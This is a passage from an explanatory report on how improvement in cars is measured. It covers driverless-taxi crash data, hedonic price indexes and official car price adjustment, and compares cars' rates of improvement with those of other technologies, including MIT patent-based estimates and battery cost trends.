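Driverless taxis replace the driver, whose reactions partly explain why anti-lock brakes were disappointing. The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project. In a 2025 paper, Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has since published similar results for 127 million miles driven up to September 2025.

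The human benchmark comes from police records of crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. This makes it much fairer than a national average, but critics still have objections. Waymo must report even minor contacts, while many human drivers never report theirs, so the researchers had to estimate the missing crashes. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat, though the actual mix of drivers and cars is the right benchmark for estimating what would happen if the taxis replaced average driving. Most of the analysis also comes from Waymo itself.

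Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, crashes involving human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and 1.4 over 127 million. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to cover about 270 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the national average, because a fleet with the average rate would still have a 5 percent chance of no deaths over that distance.

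## Can the improvement of a whole car be put into one number?

Deaths per mile can measure the benefits of both seat belts and anti-lock brakes, but they leave out fuel economy, power and comfort. Comparing cars with another kind of machine requires one rate of improvement for the whole car. Economists get one by using money as the common unit. Buyers pay more for a car with more of what they want, so price differences between cars on sale in the same year indicate how much buyers value each feature.

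Economists can use those values to calculate a quality-adjusted price, which is a product's price minus the value of changes in its features. If this year's model costs the same as last year's but has extra features worth $500, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by $500. If that price falls by the same percentage every year, the quality buyers get for each dollar grows exponentially.

### How a hedonic regression works

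Economists estimate the value of each feature with a hedonic regression, which is similar to Knittel's fuel-economy regression. The table lists six invented cars, sold over two years, that differ only in horsepower and air conditioning.

| Invented car | Year | Horsepower | Air conditioning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | no | $10,000 |
| B | 1 | 100 | yes | $11,000 |
| C | 1 | 150 | no | $12,000 |
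| D | 2 | 100 | yes | $10,450 |
| E | 2 | 150 | no | $11,400 |
| F | 2 | 150 | yes | $12,540 |

The average price rises from $11,000 to $11,463, or 4.2 percent. But cars D and E each cost 5 percent less than the first-year cars with the same features, B and C. Nobody sold a car like F in the first year. Among the first three cars, air conditioning added 10 percent to the price and 50 extra horsepower added 20 percent, so F would have cost about $13,200 (10,000 × 1.10 × 1.20). Its actual price is also 5 percent less than that.

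A regression makes all these comparisons at once:

ln(price) = a + b₁ × horsepower + b₂ × air conditioning + d × second year + error

The second-to-last feature is 1 if the car has air conditioning and 0 if not, and the last is 1 if the car was sold in the second year and 0 if not. The value of d is −0.051, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 5 percent (e^d − 1 ≈ −0.05). The average price rose by 4.2 percent. Dividing 1.042 by 0.95 gives 1.097, so the average car on sale was 9.7 percent better.

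Real prices never fit this neatly. The year term also reflects everything else that changed between the two years, such as wages, profit margins and features missing from the equation.

### Four studies of American cars

The method got its name from Court's 1939 paper, *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples*, which criticised official statistics. Court pointed out that the government's price index for one leading make had risen 45 percent between 1925 and 1935. Over the same years, list prices for comparable body types of that make fell by 9 to 16 percent, horsepower rose from 20 to 90, and more than $100 worth of optional equipment became standard. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiled the index, had compared cars by brand name alone. When a catalogue began to list the starter and tyres separately, the index changed even if buyers paid the same.

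Court worked for the car makers' trade association, which had an interest in showing that prices had fallen. His regression estimated how prices changed for cars of the same weight, wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear wheels) and horsepower. These prices fell 12.4 percent a year from 1920 to 1925 and about 7 percent a year over the next decade, then rose slightly from 1937 to 1939. Over the 19 years, the fall averaged 7.2 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. He checked the result by pairing cars of 1920 with similar cars of 1939 and found about the same total fall. But he presented the figures only as an illustration, because three features could hardly describe a car, and buyers don't want weight for its own sake.

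Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, revived the method. He used list prices of 50 to 103 four-door sedans a year, for 1937, 1950 and 1954 to 1960. He compared the cars mainly by horsepower, weight and length, with adjustments for equipment such as power steering. Between 1954 and 1960, the average list price rose by nearly 19 percent, but the quality-adjusted price rose by only 2.3 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year. Prices of one-year-old used cars implied roughly similar values for the features, which suggests that the list prices reflected what buyers valued, and not only what makers thought buyers wanted.

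His results also showed that long comparisons depend on which year's prices are used to value the changes, and neither choice is wrong. In 1950, ten extra horsepower added 3.6 percent to the price of a car, but by 1960, after powerful V-8 engines had become common, they added only 1.2 percent. The average Chevrolet, Ford and Plymouth of 1960 was 61 percent better than its 1950 predecessor if the changes are valued at 1950 prices, but only 15 percent better at 1960 prices. The official consumer price index for these makes rose 31 percent, so their quality-adjusted price fell 18 percent by the first measure and rose 14 percent by the second.

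In *New and Used Automobiles*, Gordon (1990) extended the record to cover 1947 to 1983, running a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years. He used weight, length and horsepower, and subtracted the price of major accessories where they were standard. From 1970 to 1983, his quality-adjusted price rose 8.0 percent a year while the average list price in his sample rose 7.5 percent, which, taken literally, implies that cars got slightly worse.

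That conclusion is hard to believe, and Gordon didn't accept it. In 1977, General Motors cut the weight of its full-sized cars by 17 percent and their length by 5 percent. The new cars had more room inside, 8 percent more trunk space and about 20 percent better mileage. A regression that values cars by weight and length records this change as a loss of quality because the new cars were lighter and shorter.

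For the earliest period, 1906 to 1940, Raff and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, collected more than 11,000 observations from trade journals. To adjust for quality, they used wheelbase, engine size or power, and the type of brakes, clutch, rear axle, drive and suspension. In 1993 dollars, the average price of the models on sale fell from $52,640 to $16,565. Adjusted for quality, it fell to about $8,100, a decline of slightly more than 5 percent a year.

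### Were the early decades the fastest?

The next table removes general inflation so that the studies can be compared. The postwar and Court figures use the overall Consumer Price Index. The row for 1950 to 1970 comes from Gordon's series, in the version that Raff and Trajtenberg joined to their own.

| Period | Study | Yearly change in quality-adjusted price, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1918 | Raff and Trajtenberg | −11.5% |
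| 1918–1940 | Raff and Trajtenberg | −1.8% |
| 1920–1939 | Court | −5.4% |
| 1950–1970 | Gordon | −1.5% |
| 1954–1960 | Griliches | −1.2% |
| 1970–1983 | Gordon | about +0.5% |

Cars improved much faster before 1918 than in any later period. The price of a given car fell by 11.5 percent a year, enough to halve it in less than six years. Raff and Trajtenberg put this at about half the pace of personal computers in the 1980s. The rate of improvement varies far too much over time to fit a single exponential.

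Court's figure for the years between the wars is about three times theirs. One likely reason is that he measured power in horsepower, while for most years they used engine size, which doesn't reflect the extra power that designers got from an engine of the same size. In Court's pairs of similar cars, average horsepower doubled between 1920 and 1939.

Raff and Trajtenberg attribute roughly 60 percent of the fall between 1906 and 1940 to cheaper production methods and 40 percent to better cars, though they warn that competition and cheaper materials also lower prices. By their measure, the average car on sale was about twice as good in 1914 as in 1906, and in 1940 it was still about twice as good as in 1906. Engineers had kept improving cars, but makers had moved towards smaller and simpler models.

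The slowdown after the war is probably real, since horsepower growth slowed too. But the later regressions exaggerate the slowdown, because they leave out mileage and most safety and pollution equipment, which improved a great deal after 1970.

### How the government adjusts car prices today

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still publishes a price index for new vehicles, but doesn't use hedonic regression to adjust it. The agency buys records of about 250,000 sales a month and matches each vehicle to its equivalent from the previous model year (*Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, 2026). When a feature has changed, manufacturers tell the agency what the change cost them.

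Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Adjustment in the CPI* (2025) gives an example. A 2020 model costs $33,550 and its 2021 successor costs $34,750. The newer car adds smartphone integration worth $50, a nine-speed transmission worth $399 and keyless entry worth $459, for a total of $908. The agency scales this up by the ratio of the newer car's retail price to its base price and adds the result to the older car's price:

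33,550 + 908 × (34,750 / 32,150) ≈ $34,531

The newer car costs 0.6 percent more than this adjusted price, so the index rises by 0.6 percent. Without the adjustment it would rise by 3.6 percent. The more a new feature costs to make, the less the index rises.

Safety equipment required by law counts as a quality improvement, so its cost doesn't raise the index. The cost of changes made only to meet air pollution standards counts as a price increase if the changes offer buyers no direct benefit. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, the agency has treated the same emissions equipment as an improvement in its separate index of producers' prices. Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone who breathes the air, but the car's owner gets very little of that benefit, so the two indexes measure different things.

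A completely redesigned car has no close predecessor, so the agency treats it as a new item and leaves it out of the year-over-year comparison for its first 12 months. Leaving it out can hide a price rise as well as an improvement. Reinsdorf, Liegey and Stewart warned in *New Ways of Handling Quality Change in the US Consumer Price Index* that an index rises too slowly if it omits price changes that occur when new car models replace old ones.

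The gap between the index and ordinary prices shows how much improvement the agency has recognised. From 1970 to 1983, the official consumer index for new cars rose 5.0 percent a year, compared with 7.5 percent for the average list price in Gordon's sample. *Sticker shock prices of new cars trucks flat for 22 years* (2019), from the financial blog Wolf Street, made a similar comparison for more recent years. The index had been flat for 22 years, while the price of a Ford Taurus had risen 55 percent, or 2.0 percent a year.

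If the Taurus was typical, the agency was attributing about 2 percent a year to better cars. But one model is a weak guide to what people paid, because the average price paid also rises when buyers switch from sedans to SUVs, even if no model gets more expensive.

The flat period ended with the pandemic. According to The Overshoot's *What the New "New Vehicles" Price Index Tells Us*, the index rose about 13 percent between February 2020 and early 2022, almost all of it after April 2021. Cars had become scarce, not worse, but a reversal of technical progress could have raised the quality-adjusted price in the same way.

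### What the adjustments miss

Car makers sell features in bundles, which makes it hard to value them separately. In the 1960 data, Griliches found that cars with power steering as standard cost 22 percent more than other cars with the same measured features. That is about $600 on a car of average price, but power steering and power brakes together cost about $130 as options. Power steering was standard mainly on luxury cars, so the 22 percent also included the price of better seats and trim.

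Regression also can't value a feature that every model gains in the same year. If all cars get a stronger body or a cleaner exhaust, there are no new cars without it to compare prices with, and any increase in price looks like inflation. Few buyers can tell in the showroom how long a car will last or how well it would protect them in a crash, so prices may not reflect improvements in either, and regression would then miss them.

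The official method avoids both problems, because a manufacturer can report the cost of a part whether or not competitors have it or buyers notice it. But the method values a part by its cost, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes research, assembly, the manufacturer's mark-up and the retailer's margin. None of these measures the part's benefit.

Anti-lock brakes cost about as much as the damage and minor injuries they prevent, so valuing them at cost makes little difference. Seat belts, though, are cheap and save more lives than any other safety equipment. They would barely count if valued at cost, and a software update that improves every car at almost no cost would count for even less.

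Legal requirements further weaken the link between the index and buyers' preferences. If a driver would have paid $100 for a device that costs $500, a law that makes it compulsory leaves that driver $400 worse off, but the index counts the full $500 as an improvement in quality. The index can also understate the benefit, because the device may protect pedestrians, whose safety the buyer may not have considered.

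Improvement is hardest to put into one number when cars serve different purposes. Court compared the problem to pricing cattle, since a butcher pays for weight and a dairy farmer pays for milk. Ford's Model T was smaller, simpler and less powerful than most cars of its time, so it was worse by the usual features. It also cost up to 40 percent less than the price estimated from those features. For a family that couldn't afford any other car, the alternative to a Model T was having no car.

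Raff and Trajtenberg conclude that their method understates the gain to such buyers. Because they lacked sales figures, they also gave every model equal weight, so the car that transformed the market counted the same as one that few people bought. Weighting models by sales would make progress in the early decades look even faster.

### Cowen and Henderson

In October 2018, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that most cars on the road were "not that much better than cars from 1969". He granted that the newer cars were safer, but thought they performed more or less the same functions. He argued that it was not that hard to improve how cars are made, but hard to make them more useful in daily life.

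David Henderson, another economist, disagreed on the blog Econlib. Besides the large fall in deaths per mile, he noted that cars now commonly run well past 100,000 miles without major trouble. He added that they have better transmissions, better mileage and more comfort, with power steering and anti-lock brakes almost standard, and that drivers can listen to whatever they like and make phone calls without letting go of the wheel.

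Several of Henderson's readers mentioned improvements that no study of weight and horsepower would include. One recalled sitting dangerously close to the steering wheel in her first cars because the seats adjusted so little. Finely adjustable seats and power steering were large improvements for her, but a tall, strong driver might hardly notice them, and a price index has to use one value for both drivers.

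Other readers thought Henderson had missed the point. One quoted a comment from Cowen's blog that having a Model T instead of no car was a far bigger change than having a modern Honda Accord instead of a Model T. Another reader tested this by estimating how far a person could travel in two hours, and got 20 miles by bicycle, 65 in a Model T and 130 in an Accord. He judged the later step to be bigger because the Accord added 65 miles and the Model T only 45. In proportion, though, the earlier step was bigger, since the Model T more than tripled the bicycle's range and the Accord only doubled the Model T's.

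The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Henderson's follow-up post, Econlib's *The Marginal Revolution Irony*, said both men were right, depending on what "much" meant. By his rough figures, a driver in 1969 could be 99 percent sure of getting home without trouble, and a driver today can be 99.9 percent sure. That is a rise of 0.9 percentage points in reliability, but a 90 percent fall in the chance of trouble. Cowen asked how much cars had added to what people can do, and most of that gain came with the first reliable cars. Henderson asked how much better a new car is than an old one, which is closer to what a quality-adjusted price measures.

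The agricultural economist Louis Bean had made a related objection in his published reply to Court in 1939. He wrote that a car of 1939 was more comfortable than one of 1919, but buyers had also come to expect more, so they weren't necessarily more satisfied. That is a good reason not to treat a price index as a measure of happiness, but it doesn't show that cars failed to improve, since a buyer in 1939 would still have chosen the newer one.

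### Which questions one number can answer

A quality-adjusted price works best over a few years, when most cars have close predecessors and the value of each feature is fairly stable. It can then show whether $30,000 buys more size, power and equipment than before. Statisticians can also use it to keep price increases that reflect better quality out of an inflation index.

A single number for how much cars have improved over half a century depends on which year's values the economist uses and on features that nobody recorded. Even a perfect index could not show whether prices fell because of better engineering, cheaper factories or stronger competition. It also could not measure how much cars have changed people's lives, because that depends on what people would have done without them.

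The postwar studies and the official index mostly suggest a gain of about 1 to 2 percent a year in what a buyer gets for the money, close to the long-run rates for mileage and power. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because horsepower is one of the main features in the regressions, so a rate based on them partly measures the growth of horsepower in dollars.

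## Have other machines improved faster than cars, and why do the rates differ?

A gain of 1 to 2 percent a year is small compared with that of computer chips, but it is fairly normal for machines that handle heat, fuel and heavy loads. Smil calculated long-run rates for several of them in IEEE Spectrum. Steam turbines in power stations converted heat into electricity about 1.5 percent more efficiently each year during the 20th century. Steelmakers needed 1.7 percent less energy per tonne of steel each year between 1950 and 2010. Lighting improved faster than other uses of electricity, but the light indoor lamps produced per watt rose only 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014.

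A group at MIT led by the engineer Christopher Magee has collected a larger set of rates. Magee started in 2003 because, he told MIT News, many things weren't improving as fast as Moore's law and he wanted to measure them. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the results. The table combines some of their rates with Smil's figures, the EPA's record for cars and rough figures for two household machines.

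| Machine | Measure | Period of the data | Average yearly change | Years to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American cars and light trucks | miles per gallon | 1975–2024 | +1.5% | 47 |
| Steam turbines | efficiency | 20th century | +1.5% | 47 |
| Steelmaking | energy per tonne | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 |
| Indoor lamps | light per watt | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | +3.1% | 22 |
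| New American refrigerators | electricity per year | early 1970s to mid-2010s | about −3% | about 20 |
| New American washing machines | energy use | 1990 to mid-2010s | about −5% | about 14 |
| Ocean liners, then airliners | speed | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | 12 |
| Airliners | speed | since 1958 | about 0 | – |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | +5.9% | 12 |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | +7.3% | 10 |
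| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | +10% | 7 |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | +13% | 6 |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | +44% | 1.9 |
| Wireless communication | data per second | 1970–2009 | +66% | 1.4 |
| Optical fibre communication | data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | +92% | 1.1 |

Triulzi and Magee give each rate as the slope k of the logarithm of performance against time. The table shows each rate as a yearly percentage, e^k − 1, so the slope of 0.363 for chips becomes 44 percent. Triulzi and Magee fitted their lines only to record-setting values and, where a series was long enough, only to values after 1976.

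Smil concluded that most gains outside electronics range from 1.5 to 3 percent a year. Only one of the 30 MIT technologies, hybrid corn, improved that slowly. But Smil mostly tracked efficiency, which has a ceiling, while the MIT group mostly tracked output per dollar or per kilogram. The choice of measure matters for cars too. Combustion engines gained 5.9 percent a year in power per kilogram, but that is the rate for the best engines, and a lighter engine takes only a little weight off a car.

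### Aircraft and household machines

The average rate of improvement over a long period can hide the fact that progress has nearly stopped, as it has for the speed of travel between continents. Large ocean liners travelled at about 35 kilometres per hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 at 885 in 1958. The Boeing 787 is only a few percent faster. Speed rose by an average of about 2.9 percent a year from 1900 to 2014, but almost all of the increase came in the first 58 years. Airliners now cruise at about 85 percent of the speed of sound, and air resistance rises steeply as they get closer to it.

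The MIT measure for aircraft multiplies speed by the number of passengers, so it could keep rising after 1958 as cabins grew. The data end in 1975, five years after the Boeing 747 entered service. Few airliners since then have carried more people, and hardly any have flown faster, so extending the measure to today would give a much lower rate than 13 percent.

The energy use of refrigerators has a history much like that of car fuel economy. After the Second World War, manufacturers built larger models and added automatic defrosting, and electricity use climbed until the mid-1970s. By the mid-2010s, under tighter efficiency standards, a new refrigerator used about a quarter as much electricity as one from the early 1970s, although it was larger. As with cars, this comparison starts close to the worst point in the record.

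The energy use of washing machines fell by about 70 percent after 1990, largely because they heat less water. Washing machines and refrigerators still do much the same job as their predecessors, and Dally's remark about his cars could also apply to refrigerators. Refrigerators already keep food cold enough, so engineers can improve them mainly by reducing what they cost to buy and run.

### How the MIT group measures a technology

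The group studies technological domains, each a set of products that do one general job using one recognisable body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they are separate domains because they rely on different science. A car contains engines, electronics and many other technologies, so it is not a domain, and none of the 30 rates is for whole cars.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe how to construct the performance measure. It should combine the factors that affect a buyer's decision, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. Researchers then collect values over several decades and fit this curve:

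performance in year t = starting performance × e^(k × t)

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, fitted exponential curves to 28 domains. In every domain, the curve accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in the logarithm of performance. They noted that even the best fits were not perfect, and that people should assume at most a nearly exponential path.

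Seventy percent is a lenient test, because almost any steadily rising series passes it. The linear path in the report's first table, which rises from 100 to 200 over 50 years, would score 99 percent. A good fit therefore shows that a technology kept improving, but is only weak evidence that it improved by the same percentage each year.

The group also compared Moore's law with experience curves, which relate falling cost to total units produced rather than to time. In a working paper of the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) concluded that Moore's law describes long-run change better when designs keep changing. Experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

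### Estimating 1,757 rates from patents

Researchers can measure how fast a technology improves only if someone has recorded its performance for decades. The 30 technologies with such records account for less than 15 percent of American patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to estimate the missing rates from the patents themselves.

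The researchers first sorted American patents into domains. The patents had classes from two systems, one American and one international, and the researchers treated the overlap between a class from each system as a possible domain. For example, 62,113 patents belonged to the American class for internal-combustion engines and 35,318 to the international class for combustion engines. If the two classes were unrelated, about 430 of the 5.1 million patents would be in both, but 20,575 were. The researchers dropped overlaps that were smaller than expected by chance or had fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains containing 97 percent of the patents.

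The researchers used centrality as their signal. Patents cite earlier patents, forming a network, and a patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. To make patents of different ages and fields comparable, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomly rewired versions of the network and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Technologies with central patents tend to improve faster, perhaps because they can borrow from many other fields.

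The researchers used the 30 technologies with measured rates to turn centrality into a rate. Triulzi and Magee's published version scores the patents that a technology cites. The average score is 0.286 for hybrid corn, 0.444 for combustion engines and 0.782 for electronic computation, and each additional 0.1 raises the estimated slope by about 85 percent. Singh and colleagues instead scored the patents within each of their 1,757 domains, three years after the patents were granted.

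Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality accounts for 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates. Benson and Magee had earlier found a predictor that did almost as well. The average number of citations a domain's patents received in their first three years had a correlation of 0.76 with the domain's improvement rate.

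Individual estimates can still be far off, although for 21 of the 30 technologies the estimated slope is within a factor of two of the measured one. The estimate for combustion engines is more than twice the measured slope (0.124 instead of 0.057), and the one for electronic computation is three times the measured slope. The estimates for the six slowest technologies are all too high, five of them by more than a factor of two, so the method probably overstates progress in slow machines, including those most similar to cars.

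According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, estimated rates of improvement range from 2 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216 percent, for a type of software that exchanges information between systems. More than 80 percent of technology domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), an economics blog post, gives the average as 19 percent and the rate for robotics as 18.5 percent.

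Robotics appears to be improving faster than most technologies. The article presents it as average, but a few very fast domains pull the average up. In the preprint by Singh and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, more than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year.

The software estimates at the top of the range deserve the least trust. No measured technology had a slope above 0.651, so a slope near 2 is far outside the range the researchers could check. The preprint gives a rate of 175.9 percent a year for software that controls combustion engines. Even if that is an ordinary compounded percentage, the software would become about 25,000 times better in ten years, and it is hard to name anything a driver would notice that has improved that much.

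Cars' slow improvement is not due to a lack of inventions. Combustion engines are among the 50 technology domains with the most patents, and Singh and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of patents in a domain and how fast it improves.

### Why changing one part can hold back a machine

Basnet and Magee (2017) offer an explanation for the differences in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. In their model, engineers in every field draw on one growing stock of ideas. New ideas come from combining old ones, so a larger stock produces more new ideas. If engineers with 1,000 ideas try 500 combinations in a year and a quarter work, the stock grows by 125, or 12.5 percent. It grows by the same percentage the next year if the number of combinations they try rises in proportion to the stock and a quarter still work. Growth would slow if useful combinations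 ran out before scientists discovered new principles.

All technologies share this growth, but they benefit from it to different degrees:

k = K × A / d

Here k is the technology's rate of improvement, K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A measures how strongly performance responds to a design change, and d is the average number of parts that a change to one part affects, including the part itself.

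A high d slows progress because an idea that improves one part may make others worse. In the simplest version of the model, cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d. After a hundredfold increase in attempts, cost falls to about a hundredth of its earlier level if each part affects only itself (d = 1), a tenth if it also affects one other part (d = 2), and about a fifth if it affects two others (d = 3).

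In a car, a more powerful engine may need a larger radiator, a stronger gearbox and better brakes, and their added weight uses up some of the extra power. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that such links are hard to avoid in machines that handle a lot of power. The parts must match each other closely to transfer power efficiently, and the machines produce side effects, such as heat and vibration, on a scale similar to the power they handle. Designers also save weight and space by giving one part several jobs. A car's unibody, for example, is both its shell and its frame, so changing its shape can also affect its strength.

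Each circuit in a chip processes information with very little power, so the efficiency lost by isolating one stage from the next matters little. Designers can then change one stage without redesigning the others.

Basnet and Magee tested the effect of d by counting words in patents. Two researchers read 60 patents on five technologies and picked out 30 words that often signalled a conflict between parts, such as "undesirable" and "prevent". They narrowed the list to six words and counted them in patents from 27 domains. Domains where these words were rarer tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002).

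That supports the model, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31 percent of the variation. The words are also an indirect measure, because an inventor may write "problem" about a slow scanner or about smuggling, as one patent on luggage scanning did, without describing any conflict between parts.

### A chip that shrinks and an engine that can't

The factor A is easiest to see in chips. Suppose engineers make every feature on a chip 10 percent smaller in length and width. About 23 percent more transistors then fit in the same area (1 / 0.9²), and each can switch about 11 percent faster, because signals have less far to travel. Together these changes allow about 37 percent more operations per second:

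1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

Performance therefore varies with the inverse cube of feature size, and A is 3. Halving the feature size would multiply performance by eight. In practice, heat largely stopped the rise in switching speed in the mid-2000s, which reduced the benefit of further shrinking.

An engine gains little from a change in size. The power released by burning fuel grows with the volume of the cylinders, while the heat lost through their walls grows with the surface area. If this heat loss takes 30 percent of the power, making the engine 10 percent larger in every direction raises its power per litre by only about 4 percent, and the engine takes up a third more space. But smaller cylinders can run faster, which may cancel out that gain. Engineers also cannot keep shrinking the engine as they shrink transistors, because it has to move a car full of people.

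Suppose the stock of ideas grows at a rate K of 0.12. A chip with A = 3 and d = 1 then has a slope of 0.36, or 43 percent a year. An engine with A = 1 and d = 2 has a slope of 0.06, or about 6 percent a year. Both rates are close to the measured ones, but this is not evidence for the model, because many other values of A and d would fit equally well.

### Physical and human limits on cars

Even a perfect engine would not let fuel economy rise very far in a car of today's size and weight. An ideal gasoline engine, with no friction and no heat lost through its walls, has an efficiency of:

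1 − 1 / r^0.4

Here r is the compression ratio, the factor by which the piston squeezes the air before the fuel burns. A ratio of 10 gives an efficiency of 60 percent, and raising it to 14 gives only 65 percent. Much higher ratios make gasoline ignite too early. The best gasoline engines in production cars convert about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into motion, and only under favourable conditions.

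The car also has to push air aside and flex its tyres. A vehicle of the 2024 average weight, with a typical drag coefficient of 0.30 and frontal area of 2.3 square metres, needs roughly 0.9 megajoules per mile at a steady 65 miles per hour. A gallon of gasoline contains about 120 megajoules, so the car would get about 140 miles per gallon if its engine wasted nothing, and about 55 if the engine were 40 percent efficient. To go much further on a gallon, the car would have to be lighter, lower, narrower or slower.

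Speed is even harder to increase. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube, so a car needs eight times as much power to overcome air resistance at 120 miles per hour as at 60. Speed limits make most of that power useless on public roads.

Tyres limit how quickly a car can accelerate and brake. On a dry road, ordinary tyres can push a car forward or slow it down with a force roughly equal to its weight. At that limit, a car takes about 2.7 seconds to reach 60 miles per hour, compared with an average of 7.5 seconds for new vehicles in 2024. Few passengers would enjoy accelerating that hard on every trip. Braking at the limit stops a car from 60 miles per hour in about 120 feet, and many ordinary cars already need little more than that.

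Road capacity limits the benefit of faster cars. If drivers stay two seconds apart, one lane carries at most 1,800 cars an hour, whatever their speed. In heavy traffic, doubling a car's top speed does not shorten the trip.

### A fast component in a slow machine

A machine that has been improving slowly can improve quickly for a time if engineers replace one of its main components with something that is improving faster. Chips also depended on improvements in other technology. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Supply Side Liberal, the MIT researchers found that better lasers were a principal driver of the steady shrinking of chip circuitry. In cars, the clearest recent example is the battery.

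The inflation-adjusted cost of lithium-ion battery packs fell from well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to a little over $100 in 2025. It fell by about 15 percent a year, halving every four to five years. Electric motors contributed much less to the change because they were already light and efficient, and their power per kilogram had long been rising by only about 3 percent a year.

The energy that batteries store per kilogram has improved more slowly than their cost. The MIT series shows a gain of 7.3 percent a year, but it ends in 2004 and includes the change from older battery types to lithium-ion. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in the early 1990s, stored about 80 to 100 watt-hours per kilogram. By 2025, the best cells in mass-produced cars stored about 250 to 300, a gain of roughly 3 to 4 percent a year. Many of the cheapest batteries store less than the best cells because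 they use iron phosphate.

Gasoline still holds about 40 times as much energy per kilogram as the best of these cells. An electric car can compete because its motor turns about 90 percent of the electricity it receives into motion, and because most trips are short.

Supply Side Liberal suggests how steady progress in a component can cause a sudden change in the market. A new technology may improve at a constant rate for decades while it is still worse than the old one, and few people notice. Once it is good enough to justify switching, buyers adopt it along an S-curve, so the market can change quickly even if the technology is improving no faster than before. This fits the recent rise in American fuel economy, much of which came from plug-in cars.

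When a component gets cheaper, the effect on the cost of the whole car depends on the component's share of that cost. An imaginary electric car might have a 60-kilowatt-hour battery and $25,000 worth of other parts that never get cheaper. At $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, the battery costs $72,000 and the car $97,000. At $110, the battery costs $6,600 and the car $31,600. If the change takes 15 years, the battery's cost falls by about 15 percent a year and the car's by about 7 percent. Few companies would have built such a car in 2010, when most electric cars had much smaller batteries.

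By the end, the battery accounts for only about a fifth of the car's cost. Halving the battery's price again would save $3,300, or about 10 percent of the car's cost.

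## How far ahead can a measured rate of improvement be extended?

A forecaster who expects batteries to keep getting 15 percent cheaper every year is extrapolating, or extending a measured trend beyond the years the data cover. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve as well as the rate, and a few decades of data often can't show which shape is right.

### Three curves through the same data

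According to Clancy's essay for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year from 1980 to 2008. Yields started at roughly 100 bushels, so the yearly growth rate fell from 1.5 percent to about 1 percent. The table shows three curves that pass through 100 bushels in 1980 and 142 in 2008.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve with a limit of 200 |
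|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 121 | 119 | 122 |
| 2008 | 142 | 142 | 142 |
| 2030 | 175 | 187 | 166 |
| 2080 | 250 | 350 | 192 |

Between 1980 and 2008 the curves stay within about 3 bushels of each other, and the weather can change yields by more than that from year to year. By 2080 the curves are more than 150 bushels apart. An S-curve with a much higher limit would be even harder to tell from the exponential, because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential.

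Economists disagree about what the corn record means. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant over those years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) expect constant research to produce constant percentage growth if ideas are not getting harder to find. By that standard, corn research has become less productive. Critics reply that the same effort still added the same number of bushels each year. Clancy finds that the two sides largely agree on the data but judge it by different standards.

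Forecasters face the same choice with car engines, whose power per litre has risen linearly for 50 years. If it keeps rising by the same amount each year, the average will reach about 155 horsepower per litre in 2074. If it grows at its average percentage rate since 1975, it will reach about 320.

### Testing formulas on past data

Researchers test forecasting methods by hindcasting. They hide the later part of a record, fit a formula to the earlier part, and compare its forecast with what happened.

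Past rates of change have been poor predictors of American fuel economy. Extending the growth rate from 1975 to 1987 gives about 46 miles per gallon for 2004, but the actual average was 19.3. Extending the decline from 1987 to 2004 gives about 16.5 miles per gallon for 2024, but the actual average was 27.2.

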